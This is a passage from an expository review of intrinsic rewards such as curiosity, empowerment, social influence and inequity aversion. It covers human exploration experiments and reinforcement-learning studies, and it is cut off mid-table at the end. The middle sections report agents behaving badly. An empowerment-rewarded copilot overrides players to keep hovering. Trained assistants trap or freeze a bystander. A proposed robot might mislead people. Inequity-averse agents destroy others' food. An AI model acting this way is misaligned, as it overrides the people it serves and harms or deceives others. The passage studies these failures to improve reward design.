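The 4-franc group is the cleaner test of curiosity, because money can't explain why its members would go back to the noise. The group mostly pursued the money, but some members still spent noticeable time among the random pictures. The researchers had excluded four people who took more than three times their group's average number of actions after the first search, treating this as a sign of inattention. Three of the four had found the 4-franc goal, and the other had found the 3-franc goal. If those three were in fact absorbed by the random pictures, the published figures understate the attraction.

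### Did people know where they were?

To check whether people kept returning to the noisy region because they were lost, Modirshanechi and colleagues gave each participant a sheet of pictures at the end and asked them to draw the connections in the maze. The sheet included the pictures from the route and the traps, one of the 50 random pictures, and one picture that had never appeared. The score was the share of true connections that a person drew minus the share of false ones, so guessing would give about 0 and a perfect map 1. The average was about 0.56 in the 2-franc group, 0.51 in the 3-franc group and 0.44 in the 4-franc group. Thirty of the 57 people drew the whole path from the traps to the last picture before the goal.

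About 28% of participants connected the fourth picture on the route with the random picture on the sheet, and nobody connected it with the picture that had never appeared. Half of those who drew the connection had never made that jump, so they had apparently understood that the disk could lead to any picture in the region.

The maps are strong evidence that people knew how to get to the goal, but weaker evidence that they knew the region was entirely random. Most participants left the connection to the random picture off their maps, perhaps because they had forgotten one picture among 50 or thought it unimportant. Before the experiment, the researchers had said only that they couldn't tell participants whether the maze involved chance. A participant might have kept exploring because they still suspected a hidden pattern in the region, which would reflect a mistaken belief about the maze more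 than a taste for noise.

### Novelty, surprise or information gain

Modirshanechi and colleagues then fitted four versions of the same learning algorithm to see which intrinsic reward best reproduced the participants' clicks. All four versions included a reward for money. One had no intrinsic reward, and the other three each had one, for novelty, surprise or information gain.

In the noisy region, a jump to one of 50 equally likely pictures carries about 5.6 bits of surprise, however often a person has made such jumps, but the information gain from each jump shrinks as the person learns the odds. Novelty depends on how rarely a picture has appeared compared with the others. Each of the 50 appears far less often than the pictures on the main route, so all of them stay comparatively novel.

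The novelty version fitted best for most participants, both overall and in each of the three groups, and information gain came second. During the first search, it predicted over 40% of individual clicks, compared with 33% for guessing, and by the fifth search it predicted over 60%. In simulations, the novelty version also matched the human data most accurately across 43 summary statistics, such as the share of time spent in the noisy region, though the surprise and information-gain versions reproduced several of the same broad patterns.

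The human result therefore doesn't support the prediction-error formula as a model of people. Modirshanechi and colleagues count machine learning's usual prediction errors as a form of surprise, and surprise fitted the data worse than novelty did. People returned to the noise, as a prediction-error agent would, but apparently for a different reason.

Even a hedged conclusion about what drove people's clicks may be too strong. Each version with an intrinsic reward had 27 adjustable parameters, and Modirshanechi and colleagues say that their models may be better understood as "data-summarization tools" than as theories of how people think. The comparison shows only which of four models best summarizes the data. An untested process, such as a habit of clicking on unfamiliar things in case they turn out to matter, could produce the same clicks.

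### Changing channels and watching static

Modirshanechi and colleagues acknowledge that their results appear to contradict a long-standing belief that people aren't prone to the noisy TV problem. They explain that the contradiction is only partial because their participants brought up each new picture by clicking, much as a viewer changes channels, rather than watching grey flicker. The agents in Burda and colleagues' maze had similar control through a remote. Modirshanechi and colleagues compare this behaviour with endless scrolling on social media, where people keep looking for new videos despite having better things to do. This is only an analogy, since they didn't study social media users.

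The random pictures were also distinct images that a person could recognise and remember. Two frames of static differ just as much pixel by pixel, but they look the same to a person. Someone could easily click through random pictures for half an hour and walk away from static after ten seconds. A novelty bonus would produce both behaviours if it counted each picture as a separate state and all static as one.

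### Why people approach uncertainty in one task and leave it in another

Kidd's infants and Poli's students explored with no reward on offer, while participants in the maze could earn money. Modirshanechi and colleagues warn that searching for a goal may have different causes from passive viewing or seeking information with no practical use. The findings are also more similar than they first appear, because novelty had a strong influence in the hide-and-seek game too.

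Dubey and Griffiths, in *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity*, offer a theory of when people should prefer the unfamiliar. They imagine a learner that will meet some things again and will benefit from knowing how to respond to them. Let p be the probability of meeting a given thing again, h the amount of exposure the learner has already had to it, and γ the speed at which it can be learned (a different γ from the discount factor). The learner's confidence about that thing is 1 − e^(−γh). The value of its knowledge is the sum of p times confidence over all the things it might meet. Curiosity about one of them is the rate at which further exposure would increase that value:

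curiosity = γ · p · e^(−γh)

If past exposure does not predict what will turn up later, p is the same for everything. Curiosity is then highest when h is 0, so the learner prefers whatever is newest. If familiar things are more likely to return, with p proportional to h, curiosity is proportional to γh · e^(−γh). This is 0 for something completely new, peaks when confidence reaches about 63%, and falls again as the thing becomes well known. The same learner can therefore look like a novelty seeker in one setting and like Kidd's infants in another.

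Dubey and Griffiths tested this with 40 trivia questions and 253 people. Participants could see the answer to any question by waiting an extra ten seconds, and later took a quiz with a small cash bonus. Those who knew the quiz would favour questions they had felt confident about were most likely to wait for an answer when they were moderately confident. Those who knew it would draw questions at random were most likely to wait when they were least confident. Both groups saw the same questions, so the difference came from which answers they expected to need.

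This could explain part of the attraction in the maze. For someone who had found only 2 francs, a better goal might lie behind any unfamiliar picture, and a picture's familiarity did not indicate where that goal was. The theory explains less about the 4-franc group, whose members had no better goal to look for. It also predicts no curiosity about pure noise, however novel, because γ is 0 for anything that nobody can learn. To be curious about the random pictures, a person would have to overestimate how learnable or useful they were. Dubey and Griffiths allow for such mistakes and use them to explain the appeal of British detective shows, where the plot makes the murderer's identity feel important although the viewer will never need to know it. But if the theory can attribute any fixation to a wrong estimate, observing a fixation hardly tests it.

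People may also avoid something uncertain because learning about it takes too much effort. Abir and colleagues, in *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*, had 194 people learn about four tables, each with two decks of coloured cards. On each turn, a person chose between two tables and turned over a card. After an unpredictable number of turns, they had to say which deck on each table contained more of a given colour, and received 25 cents for each correct answer.

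People usually chose the table they were less sure about. But on about a fifth of the turns, when they knew very little about either table, they chose the one they knew better. Abir and colleagues suggest that this limits the mental effort of exploring. People who made this choice more tended to be better learners, though among people equally drawn to uncertainty in general, those who avoided uncertainty more did somewhat worse on the test. With enough cards, people could have learned nearly everything in this task, so an infant who looks away from a complicated event, or a student who dislikes the noisiest character, may be saving effort without judging that there is nothing to learn.

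Abir and colleagues also found that uncertainty predicted people's choices better than expected information gain did. People kept going back to the tables that were hardest to learn because they remained unsure about them. This is a mild version of what happens to an agent at a noisy TV, and it happened even though people were trying to learn and had no reward to distract them until the test.

The premise about the noisy TV therefore holds only in some conditions. When there is nothing to win, people tend to stay where they are improving, and they like the noisiest option least. When a reward might be hidden somewhere, they keep returning to random pictures, and a few continue even after no reward is left. None of these experiments showed people plain static, the case in which most people find the claim obvious.

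### Empowerment in an alchemy game

The empowerment measure gives people no reason to keep watching a noisy TV they can't control, but it predicts that they will prefer situations with more options.

In *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023) looked for this preference in 29,493 players of the online game Little Alchemy 2. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine two elements at a time to try to make new ones. There are 720 elements to discover, but only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations work. The game gives no external reward, yet some people play for hours.

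The researchers defined an element's empowerment as the number of other elements it can help to make. Combining life with clay gives "human", which leads to 83 further elements, while combining it with space gives "alien", which leads to one. Because this measure counts options instead of calculating channel capacity in bits, the study tests the idea behind empowerment more than the formal measure. Players can't see the full list of combinations in advance, so the researchers approximated their expectations with neural networks that had learned from other parts of the game and used the meanings of the elements' names.

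They then compared each combination a player tried with a random one the player could have tried. Players tended to choose combinations with higher expected empowerment. They also tended to choose elements they had used less often, which the researchers call uncertainty-guided exploration. To see whether this depended on everyday knowledge, the researchers ran two smaller versions of the game with the same underlying combinations: "Tiny Alchemy", which kept the meaningful names and pictures, and "Tiny Pixels", which used nonsense names and scrambled pictures. The coefficients in the table show how strongly each factor predicted players' choices.

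| Game | Players | Empowerment | Uncertainty | Elements in final inventory (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little Alchemy 2 | 29,493 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 51 |
| Tiny Alchemy | 97 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 89 |
| Tiny Pixels | 98 | −0.05 | 0.09 | 28 |

The preference for empowering combinations disappeared when the names were meaningless. This is expected from the theory, since people can't seek out options without some idea of which actions create them.

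Players were more likely to continue after making elements that led to many others, but more likely to stop after succeeding more often. The researchers suggest that people like to end on a high. If players wanted only to succeed, recent successes should have kept them playing.

Other motives could still explain much of the result. A failed combination produces nothing to build on, so a player who only wanted combinations to work would often choose the empowering ones too. When Brändle and colleagues compared successful choices only with successful alternatives, and failures only with failures, the coefficient for empowerment was 0.08. That analysis used the true list of combinations instead of the networks' estimates, so the figure isn't directly comparable with 0.38, but it suggests that empowerment contributes only modestly on its own. Players also strongly tended to reuse elements they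 had just used, with a coefficient of 1.76. The game encourages this by leaving elements in the play area after a failed combination.

A desire for options is also hard to separate from a desire for new elements. A player who wants to see as many new things as possible and thinks a few steps ahead will also choose "human" over "alien". Brändle and colleagues add that a player might have a particular goal, such as making a solar cell or chicken soup. Each of these players would seem to be seeking empowerment for at least part of the game.

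The model also treats players' expectations about the elements as fixed, although people must revise them as they play. *From Curiosity to Competence* cites the study when it criticises accounts of competence for often neglecting how exploration changes a learner's model of the world. *Uncertainty-driven little alchemists* uses the same game to compare adults with children, who may explore differently because they have different knowledge and assumptions.

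### People and agents in one open world

In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) calculated empowerment as a channel capacity, which is closer to the formal measure. They had 24 adults and 26 children (average age about 9) play Crafter, a game like Minecraft in which players gather materials, make tools and try to stay alive. Participants could play for up to 20 minutes. They learned what the buttons did but received no goal and saw no score.

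The researchers also trained artificial agents in the same game. Two had intrinsic rewards, one for visiting varied states and the other related to information gain. A third had a task reward for unlocking the game's achievements and staying alive. The adults explored more successfully than either agent with an intrinsic reward on every measure. The agents needed more than a hundred times as much experience to reach similar scores.

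Lidayan and colleagues calculated three quantities for each person and agent. Entropy measured how varied the player's visited states were. Information gain was approximated from how often the player had tried each action in each state. Empowerment measured how much a single action could determine the next state, summed over all states. People with higher entropy and empowerment unlocked more achievements, but information gain showed no such relationship.

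The correlation is weaker evidence that empowerment motivates people than it may seem. The game's achievements mark meaningful changes a player can make. The researchers estimated empowerment from the effects each player had produced, and they treated untried actions as having random results. Discovering how to make a pickaxe therefore raises both a player's achievements and their estimated empowerment. The correlation could arise in someone who explored well without caring about control. Similarly, the agent with the task reward was not rewarded for empowerment, but it reached about the same empowerment as the agent with the information-gain reward and more than the agent with the reward for varied states.

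The poor results for information gain are also hard to interpret. The approximation rewards trying a new action in a familiar place, even when the action does nothing, so it is more like a novelty bonus than a measure of how much beliefs change. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that people could score highly by pressing many useless buttons. Someone who quickly inferred that a button was useless would gain real information and then stop pressing it.

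During play, entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment rose steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that variety may be the better guide early on and control later. That is possible, but empowerment would tend to rise with experience anyway, because the total includes every effect a player has discovered. The researchers didn't train an agent to maximise empowerment, so we can't tell from the study whether such an agent would play as people do.

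The recordings of what players said to themselves suggest a different motive. Among the ten children who talked enough to analyse, those who more often voiced a goal, such as needing meat or wanting to mine something, also unlocked many more achievements per attempt (a correlation of 0.8). Lidayan and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and ten children is a very small sample. But a child who says "I need meat!" wants a particular outcome, and the empowerment measure doesn't distinguish one outcome from another.

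An experiment could separate the two by giving players a choice that neither game offered, between a tool that does one useful thing and a machine with a hundred settings that do nothing interesting. An agent that maximises one-step empowerment would stay with the machine.

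## Experiments in which the reward concerns someone else

A curiosity or empowerment reward usually depends on the situation of the agent that receives it, but a programmer can also make a reward depend on someone else, for instance by giving a robot points for how much a nearby person is able to do. A part of such a reward that is named after a social motive, such as inequity aversion, is a social reward term. An "empowering" robot that does something its name doesn't suggest can harm other people, whereas a "curious" agent that gets stuck at a screen harms only its own task.

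### Assistants rewarded for a person's options

In 2017, Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani proposed empowerment as a replacement for Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, which order robots to protect and obey people. According to Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, the proposal doesn't depend on language and combines three rules of thumb, one of which is to keep the human's empowerment high. A robot following that rule wouldn't need a definition of "harm" if it could calculate what a person was able to do next.

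Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, trained assistants on this idea. Most assistants try to infer a person's goal from what the person does, and a wrong guess can make their help useless. Du and colleagues instead added the person's empowerment to the assistant's reward:

reward = task reward + c × the person's empowerment

The number c sets how much the empowerment term counts.

The first test used a grid where four heavy blocks hemmed in a simulated person. The assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see the person's goal. An assistant that had to decide between two candidate goals, one of them correct, got the person to the goal in all 100 trials, in 2.57 steps on average. When the true goal was missing from its list, it succeeded in only 55% of trials. It sometimes put a block on the real goal, and the person then stood beside the block until time ran out. The assistant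 with the empowerment term succeeded every time without any list of goals, although the person needed 4.8 steps on average.

Du and colleagues next used Lunar Lander, a video game in which a player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Calculating empowerment was too slow for an assistant that had to learn while people played, so they simulated ten random continuations from each state and used the variance of the lander's final positions as a substitute.

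Variance and empowerment can rank situations differently. Suppose a lander can reach any of eight pads in a row, spaced 1 metre apart, or either of two pads 10 metres apart. The eight pads give more empowerment (3 bits against 1) but less variance (5.25 against 25). Variance also includes scatter that nobody controls, which empowerment leaves out, so a spot where random gusts threw the lander about would score well on variance, which brings back the noisy TV problem. Du and colleagues acknowledge that using variance in place of empowerment assumes equal noise everywhere. The gust example is inferred from the formula, and their experiment had no gusts.

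Twenty people played 50 rounds with each of two copilots, which could override the player's commands. Both copilots earned a reward for landing at the right place but couldn't see where it was, and one also had the empowerment term in its reward. Players landed successfully in 33% of rounds with that copilot and in 17% with the other. They also rated their control over the lander higher with it, 4.7 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale, but this difference was no longer significant after correcting for the number of questions. The rating is relevant to the name "empowerment" because, in Zimmerman's account, empowered people believe they can influence events. The study gives good evidence that the empowerment term helped people land, but only weak evidence that it made them feel more in control.

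Du and colleagues observed that when they set c too high, the copilot tended to override the player and hover. A hovering craft can reach more places than a landed one, so the copilot preserved the player's options by preventing the landing the player was attempting. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) describes the general risk that maximising empowerment may conflict with a person's goal when pursuing that goal limits their capacity to pursue others. Landing is such a goal, and so is signing a long lease. The paper also warns that someone has to choose whom to empower, and that a designer could easily reverse the sign of the reward and build an "assistant" that minimises a person's empowerment.

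### Helping one person at another's expense

The choice of whom to empower matters when more than one person is present. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using 5-by-5 grids with walls and movable boxes. A simulated user and a simulated bystander each took the shortest path to a goal, earned a point on arrival and then got a new goal elsewhere. An assistant learned to help the user, and nothing in its reward concerned the bystander.

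The researchers trained assistants with two kinds of reward. One was the user's empowerment, and the other, called goal inference, was for helping the user towards a particular goal. They also varied what the assistant could do, from pushing adjacent boxes to moving any box on the grid and freezing the bystander for three steps at a time.

Yang and colleagues' algorithm measures a person's empowerment by simulating many three-step sequences that start with each available move, while everyone else moves at random. The score is the mutual information between the first move and the person's final position when all first moves are equally likely. A bystander shut in a corner ends up in the same place whatever it tries, so it scores 0 bits. They call this "effective" empowerment because the algorithm doesn't search for the best mixture of actions, so the score can't exceed the channel capacity.

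They added up these scores over a 50-step episode, giving later steps less weight, and compared the bystander's total with the trained assistant to its total with an assistant that acted at random. If the total was lower with the trained assistant, they counted the layout as a case of disempowerment. The table gives the share of such layouts among 100 random ones for each kind of assistant.

| What the assistant can do | Rewarded for user's empowerment | Rewarded for user's goal |
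|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

For assistants that maximised the user's empowerment, the results ranged from 27% to 56%. The range of 27% to 96% in Yang and colleagues' summary covers both rewards.

Sample episodes from the worst-affected layouts show how the harm happened. An assistant that could only push boxes pushed them towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stayed on the goal square for the rest of the episode. One that could also pull boxes built a narrow gap and stood in it. Some assistants that could move any box left the bystander shut in a corner, because freeing it didn't benefit the user. Those that could freeze the bystander did so whenever it tried to move near the user.

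The two rewards gave similar results for the weaker assistants but very different results for the stronger ones. Yang and colleagues suspect that a goal-directed assistant freezes the bystander to stop its movements from interfering. Empowerment is already calculated on the assumption that the bystander will wander, so freezing it brings less advantage. An assistant maximising the user's empowerment also has some reason to keep the whole grid open, since the user might go anywhere. The assistant's ignorance of the user's goal therefore seems to have somewhat protected the bystander.

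They also prove a condition under which the bystander must lose. Suppose that in each episode the trained assistant makes ten more choices that help the user and hurt the bystander than a random assistant would, and that each takes at least 0.2 bits from the bystander. The bystander then loses at least 2 bits, and its total falls unless other effects offset this loss. The theorem mostly just adds up losses, but it shows that a crowded layout isn't enough, because the assistant must also take the opportunities the layout offers.

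The percentages depend heavily on the set-up. The program that generated the layouts placed boxes around the user to give the assistant something to do, and a 5-by-5 grid leaves little room for anyone else. The user and bystander never changed their behaviour in response to the assistant. The trained assistant was compared with a random one, which sometimes frees a trapped bystander by accident. A trained assistant that leaves the bystander alone can therefore count as disempowering it, even though the bystander is no worse off than with no assistant at all. The definition refers to the trained assistant's behaviour, but the published algorithm moves the assistant at random during the simulated steps, so the scores reflect how the assistant has arranged the grid more than how it would respond to the bystander's next move.

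Yang and colleagues reduced this harm by rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested this joint reward on 110 layouts where people had to fetch a key before entering their goal. In 106 of these, an assistant whose reward covered only the user had disempowered the bystander. The joint reward increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander reached its goals more often, but the user did so less often. Yang and colleagues weighted the two people equally and acknowledge that they have no principled way to set the weights.

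Rappaport's definition of empowerment applied to organisations and communities as well as individuals. An assistant that blocks one person's way to give another more options increases the quantity it is rewarded for, but a community psychologist would be unlikely to say that it had empowered the people in the room.

### Bits and the power to reach goals

Adding the bystander's bits to the user's would not help if bits were the wrong thing to count. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose to measure power by the goals a person could reach. For each possible goal g, they define the person's capability C(g) as the discounted probability that the person would reach g if they tried. The person's individual power is then

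I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where the sum covers all the possible goals and ζ is a number above 1. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2, which gives more credit for a few reliable options than for many unreliable ones. Ignoring the discount for delay, someone who can reach any of eight goals with certainty has log₂ 8, or 3 bits, just as under the older measure.

The two measures diverge when people make mistakes. Suppose a person choosing from a menu is eleven times as likely to pick the option they want as any one of the others. The probability that they pick the right one is 11/20 with ten options and 11/110 with a hundred. The table uses ζ = 2 and again ignores the discount.

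| Options on the menu | Chance of getting the one they want | Empowerment | Individual power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 10 | 55% | 3.32 bits | 1.60 bits |
| 100 | 10% | 6.64 bits | 0 bits |

By the goal-based measure, this person has the most power with ten options, and no more with a hundred than with one. A robot that maximised empowerment would keep adding options, because channel capacity is calculated for someone who never makes mistakes when choosing. Heitzig and Potham also show that their robot would sometimes ask people to confirm an order, which a robot maximising empowerment would have no reason to do. Their robot would ask once if the person was fairly patient and pressed the wrong button 10% of the time.

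For several people, they combine the individual scores as follows:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum now covers people, and a larger ξ gives more protection to those with little power. If ξ = 1 and two people have 1 bit each, P is 0. If a robot then takes away one person's only bit, P can't rise above 0 however much power the other person gains. Under Yang and colleagues' joint reward, which adds bits, a gain of 3 bits for the user would outweigh the loss.

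Heitzig and Potham work from axioms and small worked cases, and they trained no agents. They predict that when accurate beliefs would leave people less able to reach their goals, their robot might mislead people about how others will behave. Such deception fits the word "empowerment" badly, because Zimmerman's empowered people understand their social setting. Someone who can reach more goals because a robot has deceived them is at best partly empowered. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for false beliefs.

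Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect the two measures through a third, which they call goal revelation. It is the mutual information between the person's goal G and the course of events ξ (here a sequence of states, not the number in the formula for P):

I(G; ξ) = H(G) − H(G | ξ)

Goal revelation is how much an observer could learn about what a person wanted by watching what happened. It provably never exceeds empowerment, and high individual power provably guarantees a minimum amount of it. If a person has two possible goals and would reach whichever one they pursued with probability 0.9, an observer must be able to learn at least 0.53 bits about which one they were pursuing.

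The reverse doesn't hold, because an outcome can reveal what a person wanted without being what they wanted. For example, a heater might have a "warmer" and a "cooler" button, each of which works 90% of the time and otherwise does nothing. If the person is equally likely to want either change, the outcome reveals 0.9 bits about what they wanted. If the wires are swapped, the outcome still reveals 0.9 bits, because an observer who knows about the swap can infer the wish from the opposite result. The person's empowerment is also unchanged, but they never get the temperature they want. A real person would soon learn to press the other button, so the example assumes someone who keeps trusting the labels.

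The heater, like the board of useless switches, is a constructed case. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also generated 1,000 random 50-state environments. In 57.8% of them, the state with the most empowerment also had the most goal revelation. The conditions favoured agreement between the two measures, because every outcome counted as a possible goal and no wires were crossed.

The goal-based measure requires someone to decide which goals count. Heitzig and Potham require every state of the world to satisfy at least one possible goal. If a designer lists each pattern of the useless switches as a separate goal, flipping them counts as power again. In their comparison, where each outcome is a separate goal, ζ is 1 and the person never makes mistakes, individual power is at least as large as empowerment. The improvement therefore comes from the list of goals and the model of human error, which the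 designer has to supply.

### Social influence

An agent can also earn a reward for its own effect on others. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents for changing what other agents do. After each action, the program asks how another agent would have behaved if the first had acted differently. Agent k's influence reward is

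c = Σ D[ p(aⱼ | aₖ) ‖ p(aⱼ) ]

Here p(aⱼ | aₖ) is the probability distribution over agent j's actions in the current situation, given what k did, and p(aⱼ) is the average of that distribution over the actions k could have taken. D is a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another, and the sum covers all the other agents. The average of this reward is the mutual information between the agents' actions, so Jaques and colleagues describe it as a social form of empowerment.

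The experiments used two games in which five agents collect apples worth 1 point each. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody clears waste from a river, and an agent can't pick apples while it cleans. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more are left nearby, and never grow back in a patch that the agents have stripped. An agent can also give up 1 point to fire a beam that takes 50 points from any agent it hits. The group does best if agents share the cleaning in Cleanup and limit their picking in Harvest, but each agent can gain by leaving that to others.

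Groups with the influence reward collected significantly more apples in both games, and in Harvest the agents without it hardly learned to play. In one Cleanup group, the agent with the reward learned to stand still unless it was heading for an apple, so others could infer from its movement that there were apples outside their view. In a separate test, one agent could free another from a box or keep eating from an unlimited supply of apples. It opened the box in 88% of episodes with the influence reward and in none without it.

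The formula for the influence reward has no term for help, although these agents look helpful. Suppose one agent beckons half the time, and a second turns left when the first beckons and right when it doesn't. The second agent is equally likely to go either way, but its direction is certain once we know whether the first beckoned, so the influence reward is 1 bit. The reward is also 1 bit if the first agent instead fires its beam half the time, and the second flees left when the beam fires and otherwise goes right. An agent that cleans the river gets no influence reward for it if everyone else acts exactly as they would have anyway.

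The example with the beam is a derived dissociation. Jaques and colleagues accept that an agent may influence others non-cooperatively, but they report cooperation. Opening the box happened to be both influential and welcome. A test that separated influential actions from welcome ones would let the agent choose between freeing a companion and frightening it.

Jaques and colleagues argue that the problem disappears when influence passes through messages. A listener rewarded only for collecting apples gains nothing by acting on a message unless the message helps it collect them, so a speaker can gain influence only by being useful. In the experiments with messages, agents whose actions depended more on what others sent also tended to earn more, with correlations of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. They note that the argument depends on repeated contact, because a listener that meets a speaker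 only once can't learn to ignore its misleading messages. The cooperation in the basic Cleanup experiment may also have had a second cause, because the best-performing version rewarded agents for being influenced as well as for influencing others.

Jaques and colleagues describe an earlier video-game experiment in which influence produced less sociable behaviour. In 2018, Christian Guckelsberger and his colleagues designed an opponent that maximised its own empowerment, minimised the player's, and maximised its influence over the player's next state. They found that the influence term tended to keep the opponent close to the player. The opponent is also an example of the reversed sign, because it minimised the player's empowerment.

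Later work has often described such rewards in terms of control. *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) rewards an agent for its effect on another agent's next state and says that this lets it "take control" of others. All the agents share one team reward, so an agent that disrupts a teammate also loses team reward. *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concentrates the agents' influence on key parts of the environment. "Influence" is a fairly accurate name for all these rewards, because the ordinary word also covers threats. "Social" may mislead readers who take it to mean sociable.

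### Inequity aversion

A name that mentions inequity suggests a concern with justice. In 1999, the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula to explain why people in experiments often share money or pay to punish others when neither brings them any gain. (Economists have long disputed whether such a formula has to describe how people think.) For person i in a group of N, it is

Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

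Here rᵢ is the person's own payoff, and each sum covers the other people. The α term penalises the person for getting less than others, and the β term penalises them for getting more.

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, turned this formula into a reward for agents in Cleanup and Harvest. Because agents pick apples at different moments, they compared running totals in which older rewards gradually fade:

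e(t) = γλ · e(t − 1) + r(t)

The number λ controls how quickly past rewards fade. If γλ were 0.9, an apple picked ten steps ago would count as 0.35 of an apple, and one picked fifty steps ago as almost nothing. An agent that had picked most of the apples early would soon count as no better off than its neighbours.

The penalty for being ahead worked best in Cleanup. When all five agents had it, two of them regularly cleaned the river and the group collected many apples. In Harvest, the penalty for being behind worked better, and one agent with it was enough, because that agent fined those who picked too much. The benefit disappeared when Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties. Much of the success therefore came from penalising agents immediately for behaviour whose harm would otherwise have shown up only later.

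They also built small two-room games modelled on experiments in which people divide money. In one, the agent on the right could press a button that removed all the apples its richer neighbour hadn't yet eaten, without getting any itself. Agents with no social reward term never pressed the button, but agents with the penalty for being behind did.

The formula can make it worthwhile for an agent to destroy another's apples. Suppose two agents have 10 and 4 apples, and α is 5, the value that gave Hughes and colleagues their strongest results. The poorer agent's score is 4 − 5 × 6 = −26. If it destroys six of the other's apples, its score rises to 4. If neither agent had any apples, its score would be 0, still better than −26. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) notes that the term concerns differences rather than levels.

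Destroying food that nobody else gets conflicts with most ideas of fairness, so this is an observed dissociation between the formula and fairness. It is less clear whether the behavior separates the agents from people. The Harvest groups also lost huge amounts to fines, and Hughes and colleagues note that people in laboratory games waste resources on punishment in a similar way. The formula may therefore describe some people quite well but fairness badly.

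Hughes and colleagues call the two penalties "reductionist models" of envy and guilt. They later write of "guilty agents" without that qualification, and *Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (2026) uses the word in its title. In people, guilt usually follows from having done something wrong. The β term depends only on the reward totals, so it applies equally to an agent that robbed its neighbour and to one that happened to start beside a full tree. In the experiments, Hughes and colleagues also found that the "guilty" agents were easy to exploit and that cooperation required nearly everyone to have the penalty.

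The formula also leaves out what each agent could have obtained. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with two prisoners who can each stay silent or betray the other. One has a previous conviction, which adds five years to any sentence.

| Choices | First prisoner's sentence | Sentence of prisoner with a conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay silent | 1 year | 6 years |
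| Only the first betrays | 0 years | 8 years |
| Only the one with a conviction betrays | 3 years | 5 years |
| Both betray | 2 years | 7 years |

If the first prisoner stays silent, the prisoner with a conviction can save one year by betraying them. With α at 5, the inequity term raises the advantage of betrayal from 1 to 16. Staying silent scores −6 − 5 × 5 = −31, while betrayal scores −5 − 5 × 2 = −15 because it narrows the gap from five years to two. The term penalizes a difference that neither prisoner caused in this game, as if it were an injustice that betrayal partly remedies.

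Demir and colleagues also observed the problem in training, using versions of standard games in which agents had unequal opportunities. Comparing raw rewards could encourage agents to defect. Their main fix rescales each agent's result between its worst and best so far. When both prisoners stay silent, each then scores 0.67, so there is no gap to close. They also weighted the social term more heavily for agents with more effect on the others, and replaced direct knowledge of other agents' rewards with local feedback. With these changes, agents learned to cooperate faster than under the existing methods. The original term remains a standard comparison, for example in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), which combines concern for others with fairness.

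Rescaling removes the extra incentive to betray, but it also treats one year in prison as equal to six. Some people would call that fair because the longer sentence reflects an earlier crime, and others would object that the prisoner has already served time for that crime. Neither the original formula nor the rescaled one includes the information needed to decide between these views. Rescaling would also treat a person with very poor prospects as equal to a rich one if each was doing as well as they ever had.

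## Which features of curiosity the rewards leave out

Another way to test the name "curiosity" is to list what curiosity involves and check each formula against the list. Ady and colleagues drew up such a list from studies of people and animals. A 2026 paper that Schmidhuber co-wrote applies a different list, drawn from earlier work on curious machines, to language models.

### Five properties of specific curiosity

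Ady and colleagues describe specific curiosity as the condition people mean when they say "I am curious to know X", where X is something they know they don't know. In a G. K. Chesterton story, for example, a neat room has a splash of dark fluid on one white wall. Readers don't know how the fluid got there, but they know what fluids and walls are, so they can form the question and would recognise an answer. On the next page, a waiter explains that two clergymen threw soup at the wall. The question and its answer have to come on different pages, and Ady and colleagues think that research on curiosity has often blurred the difference between what raises a question and what answers it.

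They list five properties:

- **Directedness towards a known unknown.** Curious people act to get a particular answer. In one study, researchers put a trivia question beside a lift with a note that the answer was in the stairwell, and more people used the stairs.
- **Ceasing when satisfied.** Once people have the answer, they stop looking for it, although it may raise another question.
- **Voluntary exposure.** People seek out things that will make them curious, such as detective novels.
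- **Transience.** Curiosity ends when something else takes a person's attention. A shopper may be desperate to read about a film star at the checkout and forget the story on the way home.
- **Coherent long-term learning.** People tend to be curious about things connected with what they already know, so their knowledge builds up in particular subjects.

The evidence for these properties is uneven. Ady and colleagues acknowledge that few experiments have checked whether curiosity stops once people have the answer. They also describe four experiments from 2018 in which most participants declined to have someone tease them with missing information and then reveal it. They suggest that people learn to enjoy particular kinds of puzzle, and that the set-up was too unfamiliar. Some researchers write of curiosity that lasts for years, which is hard to reconcile with transience. A formula that lacks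 one of the five properties therefore differs from typical curiosity but may still match some cases.

### Three rewards checked against the list

Ady and colleagues criticise intrinsic rewards as a group and don't score individual formulas. The table applies their properties to three of the formulas.

| Property | Prediction error | Novelty bonus | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed at a known unknown | No | No | No |
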